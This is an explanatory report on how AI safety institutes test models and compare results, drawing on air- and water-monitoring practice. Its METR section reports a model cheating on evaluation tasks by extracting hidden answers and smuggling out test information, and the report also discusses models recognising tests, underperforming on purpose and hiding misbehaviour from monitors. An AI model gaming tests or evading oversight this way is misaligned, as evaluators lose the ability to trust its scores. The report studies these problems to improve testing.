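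- tests of agents, although many of the same practices apply to them;
- tests of safeguards, including red teaming;
- propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do;
- studies of human uplift;
- assessments that need an expert's judgement;
- open-world evaluations, an emerging kind of test;
- the construction of new evaluations;
- the interpretation of results.

What remains is the simplest kind of evaluation, and it was sensible to begin there. Governments still have to judge for themselves whether a score is alarming. The members plan to work on agents next. For uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) presents a first public draft of guidance, which NIST released on 24 November and opened for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".)

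### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the evaluation showed how much a single line of a protocol can matter. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent can complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may finish much faster.

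METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on over a hundred tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has this form:

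p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the agent's chance of success, and *b* describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. METR chooses its harness on a small development set and produces the final figures on a separate test set, much as the Network advises for question sets.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts a run as cheating when the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to smuggle out information about hidden tests. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

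| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose an agent attempts one long task ten times, succeeds without cheating in three runs, cheats in four and fails in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the rate is 3 out of 6, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, it is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The scoring rule alone therefore determines whether the task's length is above, at or below the agent's 50% horizon.

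The scoring rule also changes how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible rule for measuring honest work, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks properly if the shortcut had been closed. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how good the agent is at getting a high score, which could be worth knowing but is a different ability from doing the tasks honestly. The Network's guide lists ways to prevent and detect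 cheating, such as cutting off internet access and scanning transcripts, but has no rule for scoring a run in which it happens. A common protocol for agents would need such a rule, fixed before the test, and METR's practice of publishing all three figures would be a good addition.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. However, it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public material. A reporting standard should require evaluators to disclose terms like these, as METR did.

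### The American draft and the ISO proposal

Two other documents cover some of the same topics. NIST AI 800-2 is the American draft that the Network's guide builds on. ISO/IEC 42119-8 is a proposed specification from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish many of the world's technical standards.

| | Network guide | NIST AI 800-2 | ISO/IEC 42119-8 |
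|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Government institutes from the Network's ten members | CAISI, within NIST | A joint working group of two ISO/IEC committees |
| Scope | Automated tests of language models with existing question sets | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems | Quality and safety of generative AI systems that take and return text, including red teaming |
| Stage | Published in July 2026 | First public draft of January 2026; comments closed on 31 March | Approved project; the working group has prepared a draft |
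| Does it bind anyone? | No | No | No, unless a law or contract requires it |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the American draft as a set of preliminary practices for voluntary use. The first two of the draft's three parts, on choosing and running tests, correspond closely to the Network's guide. The third covers analysis and reporting, which the Network's guide covers in little detail. In July the Network was still citing the American draft as an initial public draft.

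The ISO project is broader in one respect, because it includes the adversarial testing that the Network's guide leaves out. The proposal, which the British standards body BSI published as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, defines red teaming as attacks through prompts and excludes methods such as poisoning a model's training data. It treats red teaming and benchmarks as complementary, and cites the institutes' joint testing exercises as an example of combining them. It also rules out specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. That will help the text to last, but a laboratory that used 50 prompts and one that used 5,000 could both claim to follow it.

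Singapore proposed the protocol. Work on it began on 12 September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. In mid-2026 ISO still listed it at an early stage, as a technical specification, a type of document that ISO uses for subjects too unsettled for a full standard. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that the responsible committee discussed it in Singapore in April, with more than 35 national bodies attending, and that ISO standards usually take several years of review and voting.

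The wait may be worthwhile, since China took part in the April meeting but has no seat in the Network. A finished ISO text would also be easier to write into laws and contracts. For example, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and regulators could accept an ISO specification as one way to show that they are. Until the ISO text is finished, evaluators who want practical instructions will do better with the other two documents, which can be revised much faster.

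### Tests wear out

A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR introduced the time horizon, the leading models had time horizons of around 50 minutes. In May 2026, after adding a version of Claude Mythos, METR put a notice on its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Once an agent succeeds at nearly everything in the suite, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so there is little data to constrain the fitted curve.

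Writing harder tasks is the obvious remedy, but it becomes expensive because a baseline for a 100-hour task means paying several professionals for weeks of work. METR's evaluations also usually take at least one to two weeks even with the tasks ready, which would use up a good part of the 30 days that the American framework allows for government access.

Tests also become less useful when their questions leak. Scale AI gave FedScoop this reason for withholding its DualChem data, and the Network's guide likewise suggests keeping questions or answers private. When METR uses its own private tasks to test a model with published weights, it looks for a provider that will run the model without retaining any data.

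NIST is trying this on a larger scale with a programme, launched in July 2026, in which developers submit models for testing on questions they never see. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes how outside specialists can contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that handle images as well as text. Participation is voluntary, and NIST accepts only a few outside models in the first of four phases, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The agency has also cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from early results, which come from only a few datasets.

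Secret questions protect against memorisation, but they can't stop a test from becoming too easy. They also make it harder to follow the San Diego principle that others should be able to repeat an evaluation. If only one institute holds the questions, outsiders have to trust that the questions are good and the marking is right. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and some sample questions, let a second institute inspect the rest in confidence, and replace the set regularly.

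### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its instructions suggest that it is being tested. It might refuse dangerous requests more carefully than it would for an ordinary user, or perform below its ability on a test of dangerous skills. Either way, the result would be a poor guide to how the model behaves after release. This can happen without the developer intending it, since a model can learn during training what tests typically look like.

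Sometimes a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, and evaluators can search the transcripts for such remarks. The Network asks them to report these remarks with the score and discuss how they might affect it. But a model may recognise a test without writing so, and how to measure this remains a research problem. More realistic tasks should help, because they contain fewer clues. A common protocol could make the problem worse if every institute used the same published prompts, because developers might then include them in their training data. Institutes should therefore vary the wording even when they share a method.

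METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and found a good deal of reasoning about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating, it would probably also catch something worse, such as an attempt to gain power. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model against its chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

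METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could therefore mean either that the model is safer or that it is better at hiding misbehavior. METR believes that ordinary testing before release can't distinguish between the two, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which the wording of a shared protocol can't provide.

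## Checking that different laboratories get the same result

Two institutes can follow the same written protocol and still report different scores. One of them may have made a mistake, or each may have filled a gap in the protocol in its own way. To find out, both have to measure the same thing and compare their results, which is called an interlaboratory comparison. Laboratories that test air and water have decades of experience with this. They distinguish poor measurement from differing national scales, and AI testers face both problems.

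### Identical samples with a known answer

EMEP is the joint European programme that measures and models air pollution carried across borders. Each country collects rain and air samples at its own stations and analyses them in its own laboratory. If one laboratory's results are 15% too high, a map of Europe will show too much pollution in that country.

To catch such errors, EMEP's Chemical Coordinating Centre, at the Norwegian research institute NILU, regularly prepares artificial rainwater and treated filters and sends identical sets to the national laboratories. Each laboratory analyses them by its usual method and reports its results. The centre knows how much sulphate or nitrate it put in, so it can compare each result with the true amount as well as with the other laboratories' results. EMEP wants laboratory errors of no more than 10% for these two substances.

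Organisers of such exercises, which chemists call proficiency tests, often express each laboratory's result as a z-score:

z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the test

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of what the sample contains. The standard deviation reflects how much scatter the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction means the laboratory has to look for a fault.

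Suppose a sample contains 2.00 milligrams of sulphate per litre and the standard deviation for the test is 0.10. A laboratory that reports 2.12 gets a z-score of 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2, which is acceptable. One that reports 2.25 gets 2.5, which is a warning, and one that reports 2.35 gets 3.5. If a laboratory has no systematic error and its scatter matches the standard deviation, about 5% of its results will have z-scores beyond ±2 by chance, but only about 0.3% will have z-scores beyond ±3. A laboratory could therefore score 2.5 once through bad luck, but probably not every year.

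Whether a result passes depends partly on the standard deviation, which the organiser can fix beforehand, according to how precise the data need to be, or calculate from the spread of the results. The second method can make a weak group of laboratories look better than it is. If the laboratories disagree so much that the standard deviation becomes 0.30, the reading of 2.35 gets a z-score of about 1.2 and passes.

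A bottle of artificial rain also tests only the laboratory's analysis. It can't show that a station's collecting funnel is dirty or too close to a road, so EMEP has compared different samplers by running them side by side in the field.

### Aligning national scales for rivers

Nobody can prepare a reference sample of a healthy river the way a chemist can prepare one of sulphate. The EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, requires countries to bring their rivers, lakes and coastal waters up to at least "good" ecological status, the second of five classes (high, good, moderate, poor and bad). Biologists assign the class by studying algae, larger plants, invertebrates and fish. Many countries already had their own methods for this, which the directive let them keep.

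The directive puts the methods on the same kind of scale by using the ecological quality ratio, which is the observed value divided by the reference value. The reference value is what biologists would expect in the same type of water with almost no human disturbance. If a stretch of river has 21 families of invertebrates and the reference value is 30, the ratio is 21 / 30 = 0.70.

The class also depends on where each country sets the boundaries between grades. If country A sets the lower limit of "good" at 0.60 and country B sets it at 0.75, a stretch with a ratio between the two is good in A but only moderate in B, and B has to pay for restoring it. Intercalibration means adjusting the national scales so that the same grade stands for the same quality in every country. The EU did this for the two boundaries with the most serious legal consequences, between high and good and between good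 and moderate.

Countries with similar waters worked in regional groups, such as the Alpine and Mediterranean groups, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated them. When all the countries in a group used the same method, they could compare their boundaries directly. Otherwise they ran each other's methods on shared data, or converted every national result into a common measure.

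The groups then applied two main criteria. A country's boundary could be no more than a quarter of a class below the group's average, and the methods had to rate the same site less than one class apart on average. For example, if the "good" class is 0.20 wide on the common scale and its average lower boundary is 0.70, the lowest acceptable boundary is 0.65. A country with a boundary of 0.62 would have to raise it, while one with a stricter boundary of 0.78 could keep it.

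The Commission writes the resulting boundaries into decisions that bind the member states. It adopted the first in October 2008, eight years after the directive, and replaced it in 2013, 2018 and 2024. The first decision left large gaps, particularly for fish and estuaries, and the 2013 decision still listed some results separately because they were only partly finished. The directive required countries to publish their first river basin plans in 2009 and reach good status by 2015, so they drew up those plans before their scales were fully aligned.

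Critics have also questioned what the agreement means. Europe has few undisturbed lowland rivers left, so scientists often had to estimate reference values from models, the least damaged sites or expert judgement, and an error in those values shifts every ratio. The first criterion compares each country with the group's average, so a group in which every country is too lenient would pass. The exercise also aligned the methods separately for each element, such as fish or plants, but a river's overall status is that of its worst element, so a country that monitors four elements has more chances of finding a bad one than a country that monitors two.

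Even so, intercalibration gave the countries a common meaning for "good" while letting them keep their methods and long records. That is useful for AI institutes that have built different tests and want to keep them. The EU's slow timetable is discouraging, though, because AI models change much faster than rivers.

### Three institutes test one model

The institutes' Network ran its first joint test in October and November 2024, when its members still called themselves AI safety institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, and met weekly to compare notes, while other members advised. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the organisers wanted to study the process of joint testing rather than the model, so they accepted that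 two of their three public benchmarks were probably saturated.

Two of the benchmarks produced these results:

| Institute | School maths problems, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score | Set-up for reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
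| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer that answer includes. Some reading questions have no answer in the text, and the test checks whether the model invents one.

On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States used the same eight. Singapore's first score was still about 5 points below Britain's and more than 6 below America's. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two settings. These were the parser, which is the software that picks the final answer out of the model's text, and the limit on how much the model could write, which can cut it off before it reaches an answer. Once the teams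 had aligned these settings, the same model scored 6.3 points higher in Singapore's test.

On the reading test, the American team scored 9.4 points above the British team because it had spent extra time improving its prompts, while the British team had used plain ones. Neither team had made a mistake. They had tested the model under different conditions, so debugging would not have closed the gap. The institutes suggested reporting the spread of scores across several prompting strategies, which would give readers much more information than any single score.

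Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team's prompts for every language included examples of reasoning in English, which may account for some of the difference. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, and made languages the subject of the next exercise.

### Ten languages and the problem of marking

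In the early 2025 exercise, Singapore and Japan led a test of whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Members translated more than 6,000 of them, though they translated only part of the set into some languages.

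Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages. A third language model marked the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and people at the institutes then marked them again, with each institute covering one to three languages. By the human marks, the average share of acceptable answers was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Most languages scored slightly below English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category.

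The human and automatic marks differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Usually the model had given a warning followed by harmful advice, and the automatic judge had passed the answer because of the warning. In a French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but told the user that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge marked the secret as kept.

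These errors didn't cancel out. On 400 Japanese prompts, human markers found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, while the judge flagged only 41 of those 81 and no others. For the same set of answers, an institute using human markers would therefore have reported that about 80% were acceptable, and one using this judge about 90%.

Human reviewers also disagreed. On similar answers about disabling copyright protection, the French reviewer thought the details were specific enough to act on, but the English reviewer didn't. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they marked the same answer twice. According to Vij and colleagues, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, so up to a fifth came from the reviewers.

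The common set of questions became less uniform once it had gone through nine translators and several legal systems. An English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying, so the two versions tested different things. Another prompt asked the models to reproduce T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a test of copyright violation, but Canada's marker pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there. The models also often answered in the wrong language, and one replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

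This exercise was a weaker check on laboratories than the first. Only Japan and Australia repeated Singapore's tests, in Japanese and Mandarin, with small differences in the computing environment. The report's main findings don't compare their scores with Singapore's, so readers can't see how well the institutes agreed. In most of the human marking, the markers could also see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which could have influenced them. Japan's team recommended hiding both from markers.

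Britain led a separate strand on cyberattack skills. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a summary for the Paris AI summit that February, describes testing Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 agent tasks in English and Korean and each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. The members agreed on the prompts and software before they started, which saved much of the time that the three institutes had spent in November reconciling their outputs afterwards. The summary gives no scores for this strand.

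### Agents multiply the sources of disagreement

In July 2025 the Network moved on to testing agents, in its largest exercise so far. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other led by Britain on cyberattack skills. The report identifies the models only by letters.

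The fraud and leakage strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Hindi was added, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped). Some tasks were harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. Singapore ran the tests, and other institutes translated the tasks and marked the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and tools to go with them, and France and Korea tried variations in the models, settings and judging prompt.

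Model A, the larger one, passed 46% of tasks on average and Model B passed 23%. These pass rates don't measure safety alone, because an agent could fail a harmless task by doing harm, refusing the task or failing to work the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended with the agent failing to work the tools. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each type of scenario, and separate marks for incompetence and harm.

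Runs also failed when a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, because the agent couldn't find the person. Some simulated tools didn't accept the commands that the real tools use. A few agents identified their environment as simulated, and one created a false identity on request while telling the user to use such "simulations" responsibly.

The institutes used two judge models this time. One model's verdicts differed from the human markers' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Both ranges are well above those of the earlier exercise. Agents' actions are harder to judge than single answers. If an agent starts on a fraudulent transfer and then stops to ask a question, a person may call it partial compliance while the judge model marks it as a pass. Some of the increase may also have come from the human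 markers working more independently, since Singapore now kept the judge models' verdicts off the markers' main sheet.

In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran Models E and F on two public sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. They first ran both sets with a common set-up of ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made less difference than the testers had expected. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of Intercode tasks but only about 11% of Cybench tasks, while Model F solved about 57% and 8%. Doubling the agents' token allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million (a token is a word or part of a word) produced almost no extra successes.

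Model E got worse when temperature, the setting for randomness, was above 0.85. Model F hardly changed, probably because other settings limited its randomness. The official web summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, has the two models the other way round. An institute that relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model, which is one reason to publish full reports and logs.

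Faulty test environments distorted the results more. In one Intercode task, the prompt referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. In another, the agent had to download a file that the testers could open in a browser but the agent's virtual machine couldn't reach, and both models failed every time. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed cases and 40% of Model F's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but an institute with a better-configured machine could well have got higher scores from the same models.

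UK AISI concluded that testers should try a few settings on a handful of tasks first, set the text limit high enough that raising it further wouldn't improve results, and check that every task can be solved before attributing a failure to the agent. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, expects the difficulty to grow. She told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step, from a model to a system and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result.

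### Sharing the work is different from checking it

In an EMEP comparison, every laboratory analyses the sample itself. The AI exercises began that way, but in the later ones a few institutes ran most of the tests while the rest translated, marked and analysed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of each member's part in all three exercises. The leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The record doesn't show Kenya or Canada running models in any of the three, although Kenya designed tasks for the last one. It also doesn't show whether they chose these roles.

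Dividing the work let the institutes cover ten languages, which no single institute could have done. But the results are weak evidence of whether the Kenyan and Canadian institutes would get the same results as Singapore if they tested a model alone. The division also left institutes that didn't know all the languages in charge of the marking tools. In the agent exercise, the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one strand. This would make the exercises slower and more expensive, but they would again test the institutes.

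They found no later joint exercise published by the Network. Singapore and Korea have since run one together, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). It covered 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee, in which an agent might carelessly share a password or send a file to the wrong people. Each institute contributed its own scenarios, tools and scoring criteria, and the report gives results from both implementations. This is closer to what the water biologists did, because it compares two methods instead of giving each participant part of one.

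The models tested in the Network's three exercises are now old, so their scores are no guide to how current systems perform. The sources of error are likely to last longer, because a parser can misread an answer and a disclaimer can mislead a judge whichever model wrote the text.

### When a gap between two institutes is real

Suppose two institutes test the same agent, each on its own random sample of 100 tasks from a large pool. Institute A records 42 successes and Institute B records 54. Some or all of this 12-percentage-point gap could be luck, because B may have drawn easier tasks.

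The standard error measures how much such a gap would typically vary from one pair of samples to another:

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

The observed gap is about 1.7 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 26 points, which includes zero. If the institutes were equally good at testing, they would still see a gap this large about 9% of the time. That isn't enough evidence to say that either institute made a mistake, but it doesn't show that they agree, because the true gap could be 20 points.

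Giving both institutes the same 100 tasks removes the luck of the draw. It also changes the calculation, because the results now come in pairs. The totals could arise like this:

| | B records success | B records failure |
|---|---|---|
| **A records success** | 40 | 2 |
| **A records failure** | 14 | 44 |

A still has 42 successes and B still has 54. The institutes agree on 84 tasks, so the gap between their scores comes entirely from the other 16, of which B succeeded on 14 and A on 2. If neither institute had an advantage, these 16 would split about evenly, like coin tosses. A split of 14 to 2 or more lopsided would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. The standard error falls from 7 points to about 4, and the same 12-point gap becomes strong evidence that the institutes are doing something differently.

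The gain from using the same tasks depends on how closely A's and B's results match task by task. If A's success on a task did not help predict B's, the standard error would stay at about 7. In practice, some tasks are hard for everybody and others are easy, so using the same tasks usually helps. The institutes also get a short list of 16 transcripts to read together. The three teams found the parser problem in 2024 by reading transcripts this way.

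A single attempt per task would still leave some uncertainty, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. In the July 2025 exercise, Model E both succeeded and failed on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model F did so on 45. Each institute should therefore repeat every task several times and compare success rates. The testers found that uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a small institute may not need to pay for ten.

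No statistical test can show which institute is right, though, because B's higher score could come from better elicitation or from a parser that accepts wrong answers.

### The missing reference material

EMEP's centre can tell which laboratory is right because it made the sample and knows how much sulphate it contains. Every bottle holds the same solution, which stays stable long enough for the laboratories to analyse it. Laboratories can also buy certified reference materials, which come with a value, its uncertainty and evidence of how the producer established the value.

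A model with public weights makes a good shared test item in that anyone can copy the file exactly and it doesn't decay. But nobody can determine Llama-3.1's true ability at arithmetic or hacking by inspecting the model, so the institutes had no assigned value with which to calculate a z-score for Singapore's first result. They knew only that this result differed from two others, and they had to find the reason by hand.

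The value also depends on the procedure. The reading test gave 73.3 with plain prompts and 82.7 with better ones, and both are correct for their conditions. In chemistry, biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, is likewise defined by its test, usually as the oxygen that microbes consume in five days at 20°C. Laboratories can compare their results because they all use the same time and temperature. AI institutes could similarly fix a model file, a harness, the settings and a set of tasks, and have several experienced teams establish the expected score and its normal spread. A new institute could then run the package and calculate its own z-score.

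An assigned value of this sort would be a consensus, which can be wrong. If every team used the same lenient judge, they would agree closely on an inflated score. To avoid this, an organiser could make samples whose answers it knows in advance. It could write a set of agent transcripts, plant a leaked password in some of them, and see which institutes find it. This would check their marking. To check their elicitation, it could train a small model to show a particular skill only when the user enters a certain phrase, then ask the institutes to estimate the model's capability. Neither test would show that an institute can measure how dangerous a real model is.

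Commercial models are worse as reference samples because the institutes usually reach them through a company's servers, where the company can change the software, the filters or the model itself between tests. NIST's programme of hidden tests avoids the problem by having one body supply the data, metrics and scoring, as MeriTalk reports. This makes the models comparable with one another, but a second laboratory would have to run the same tests to reveal a mistake that NIST makes every time.

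An old public model could serve for years as a check on parsers, harnesses and markers, provided the organiser kept some of the tasks secret. It would be a much poorer check on elicitation, because an institute might reproduce the expected score for Llama-3.1 exactly and still miss most of what a newer agent can do. The newer agent needs tools, prompts and working time that the old model could not have used.

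## Pooling measurements into a shared picture

Once laboratories can agree on how much sulphate a sample contains, their measurements can be combined into a map. EMEP has done this for Europe's air since 1977. Its results showed governments how much of their pollution came from neighbouring countries, which changed the agreements they were willing to sign. For frontier AI, two international groups of experts summarise the evidence, but neither runs tests.

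### The acid rain dispute

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article accusing European nations of "insidious chemical warfare". Rain and lakes had become more acidic over the previous decade, and he blamed the continent's growing emissions of sulphur dioxide. He could show the change only because others had been collecting rainwater for years. One of them, Hans Egnér, had set up a Swedish network in 1947 to find out how much the rain fertilised crops.

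*Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) reports that other governments were sceptical. Most members of the air pollution committee at the OECD, an organisation of industrial countries, thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents.

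Eleven countries then joined an OECD project that combined emission records, measurements and computer models. It produced "blame matrices", tables showing how much of each country's pollution reached each of the others. The project concluded in 1977 that foreign emissions measurably affected the air in every European country, and EMEP started the same year.

The treaty that followed was weak. In *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, Byrne (2015) describes how polluting states, including Britain and West Germany, opposed any targets for sulphur dioxide. To keep them in, the negotiators settled for a convention with no numerical goals, timetables or enforcement. But the convention did include EMEP, so countries agreed to keep measuring their emissions together even though they had promised almost nothing about them.

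### Paying for the centres

The convention did not specify who would pay for EMEP. The UN Environment Programme had covered part of the cost, but that funding was due to run out at the end of 1984. A protocol signed that September made contributions mandatory for every party inside EMEP's area. Its text, on the UN-backed treaty portal InforMEA, describes the earlier funding as "inadequate to support fully" the work plan. A country may pay partly in kind, for instance by hosting a centre. Canada and the United States are outside the area and have contributed voluntarily, according to a UN Economic Commission for Europe budget note (UNECE (2000)).

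The protocol needed ratification by at least 19 states and organisations in the area that together made more than 40% of contributions to the UN's own budget. It came into force on 28 January 1988 (Environment and Climate Change Canada, 2018), more than three years after the old funding was due to end.

The sums are modest. A later budget note, UNECE (2008), proposed about $2.4 million for 2009 and listed the countries that still owed money. The budget pays only for the international centres, because each country finances its own stations and laboratories. The convention's separate programmes for monitoring forests, lakes and other things that pollution damages never got stable funding of this kind. Grennfelt and colleagues say that, as a result, those programmes lack a common source of easily accessible data and enough money to standardise their methods.

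### From a power station to a table

EMEP's data begin as national reports. Each year, governments estimate their emissions and send the figures to a centre in Vienna, according to *CLRTAP* (2025) by the Swiss environment office, FOEN. Officials usually multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, and rarely measure every chimney. If a power station burns a million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 20 kilograms of sulphur dioxide, the report will show 20,000 tonnes. FICAP, a forum that shares the convention's methods with other regions, points to a common guidebook for these estimates.

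The Vienna centre looks for gaps and implausible figures. For example, Umweltbundesamt's *Review Stage 2* (2023), a check on Slovenia's figures, put a red flag on any national total that had changed by more than 10% since the country last reported it. Such a change may be an improvement, perhaps from a better emission factor, but somebody has to explain it. The centre also estimates missing values, because a model of Europe's air needs figures for every country. Redeyoff and Wankmüller (2025) describe the methods in *Methodologies applied to the CEIP GNFR gap-filling 2025*.

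Around 130 stations in 30 countries measure what is in the air and rain. They follow common rules on location, methods and quality control, and they have to be far from major pollution sources, since a station beside a factory would mostly measure that factory's emissions. Countries can use stations they already have. Switzerland, for example, contributes 5 of the 16 in its national network. The records also have to be long. *A chronology of global air quality* explains that weather varies so much from year to year that, in a short record, the effect of a wet spring could be mistaken for a change in emissions.

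A station's measurements don't show where the sulphur came from. To work that out, the Norwegian Meteorological Institute runs a model that uses reported emissions and the year's weather to calculate how pollutants travel, react and fall. The modellers run it once with all emissions and again with one country's emissions cut, typically by 15%. If the cut lowers the amount falling on a neighbour by 4.5 units, they divide 4.5 by 0.15 and attribute 30 units to the country whose emissions were cut. They use a small cut because the chemistry isn't fully proportional, and removing all of a country's emissions would change how other countries' pollution behaves.

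The modellers then compare the calculations with the stations' readings. EMEP (2013) published a separate report for each country with both sets of figures and tables showing whose emissions fell where. Other bodies reuse the work, including the commission that protects the Baltic Sea, which gets yearly figures on which countries' nitrogen lands on each of nine parts of the sea (HELCOM, *Contributions of emissions from different countries and sectors to atmospheric nitrogen input*, 2024). The institute also publishes the model's code, partly so that outsiders can see the assumptions and run their own scenarios, according to the project page (EMEP MSC-W, *emep ctm*).

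### Two countries and one forest

Suppose that country A emits 100 units of sulphur a year and country B emits 40. Of A's emissions, 30% fall on B. Of B's own, 60% fall on B. With invented figures for the rest, the table looks like this:

| | Falls on A | Falls on B | Falls elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From A (100)** | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| **From B (40)** | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| **Total** | 49 | 54 | 37 |

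B receives 54 units, 30 of them from A. Suppose B's forests and lakes can tolerate 25. Scientists call this the critical load, the amount of pollution below which significant harm isn't expected. Even if B closed all its factories and power stations, it would still receive 30 units. B can use the table to prove that it can't protect its forests without A's help.

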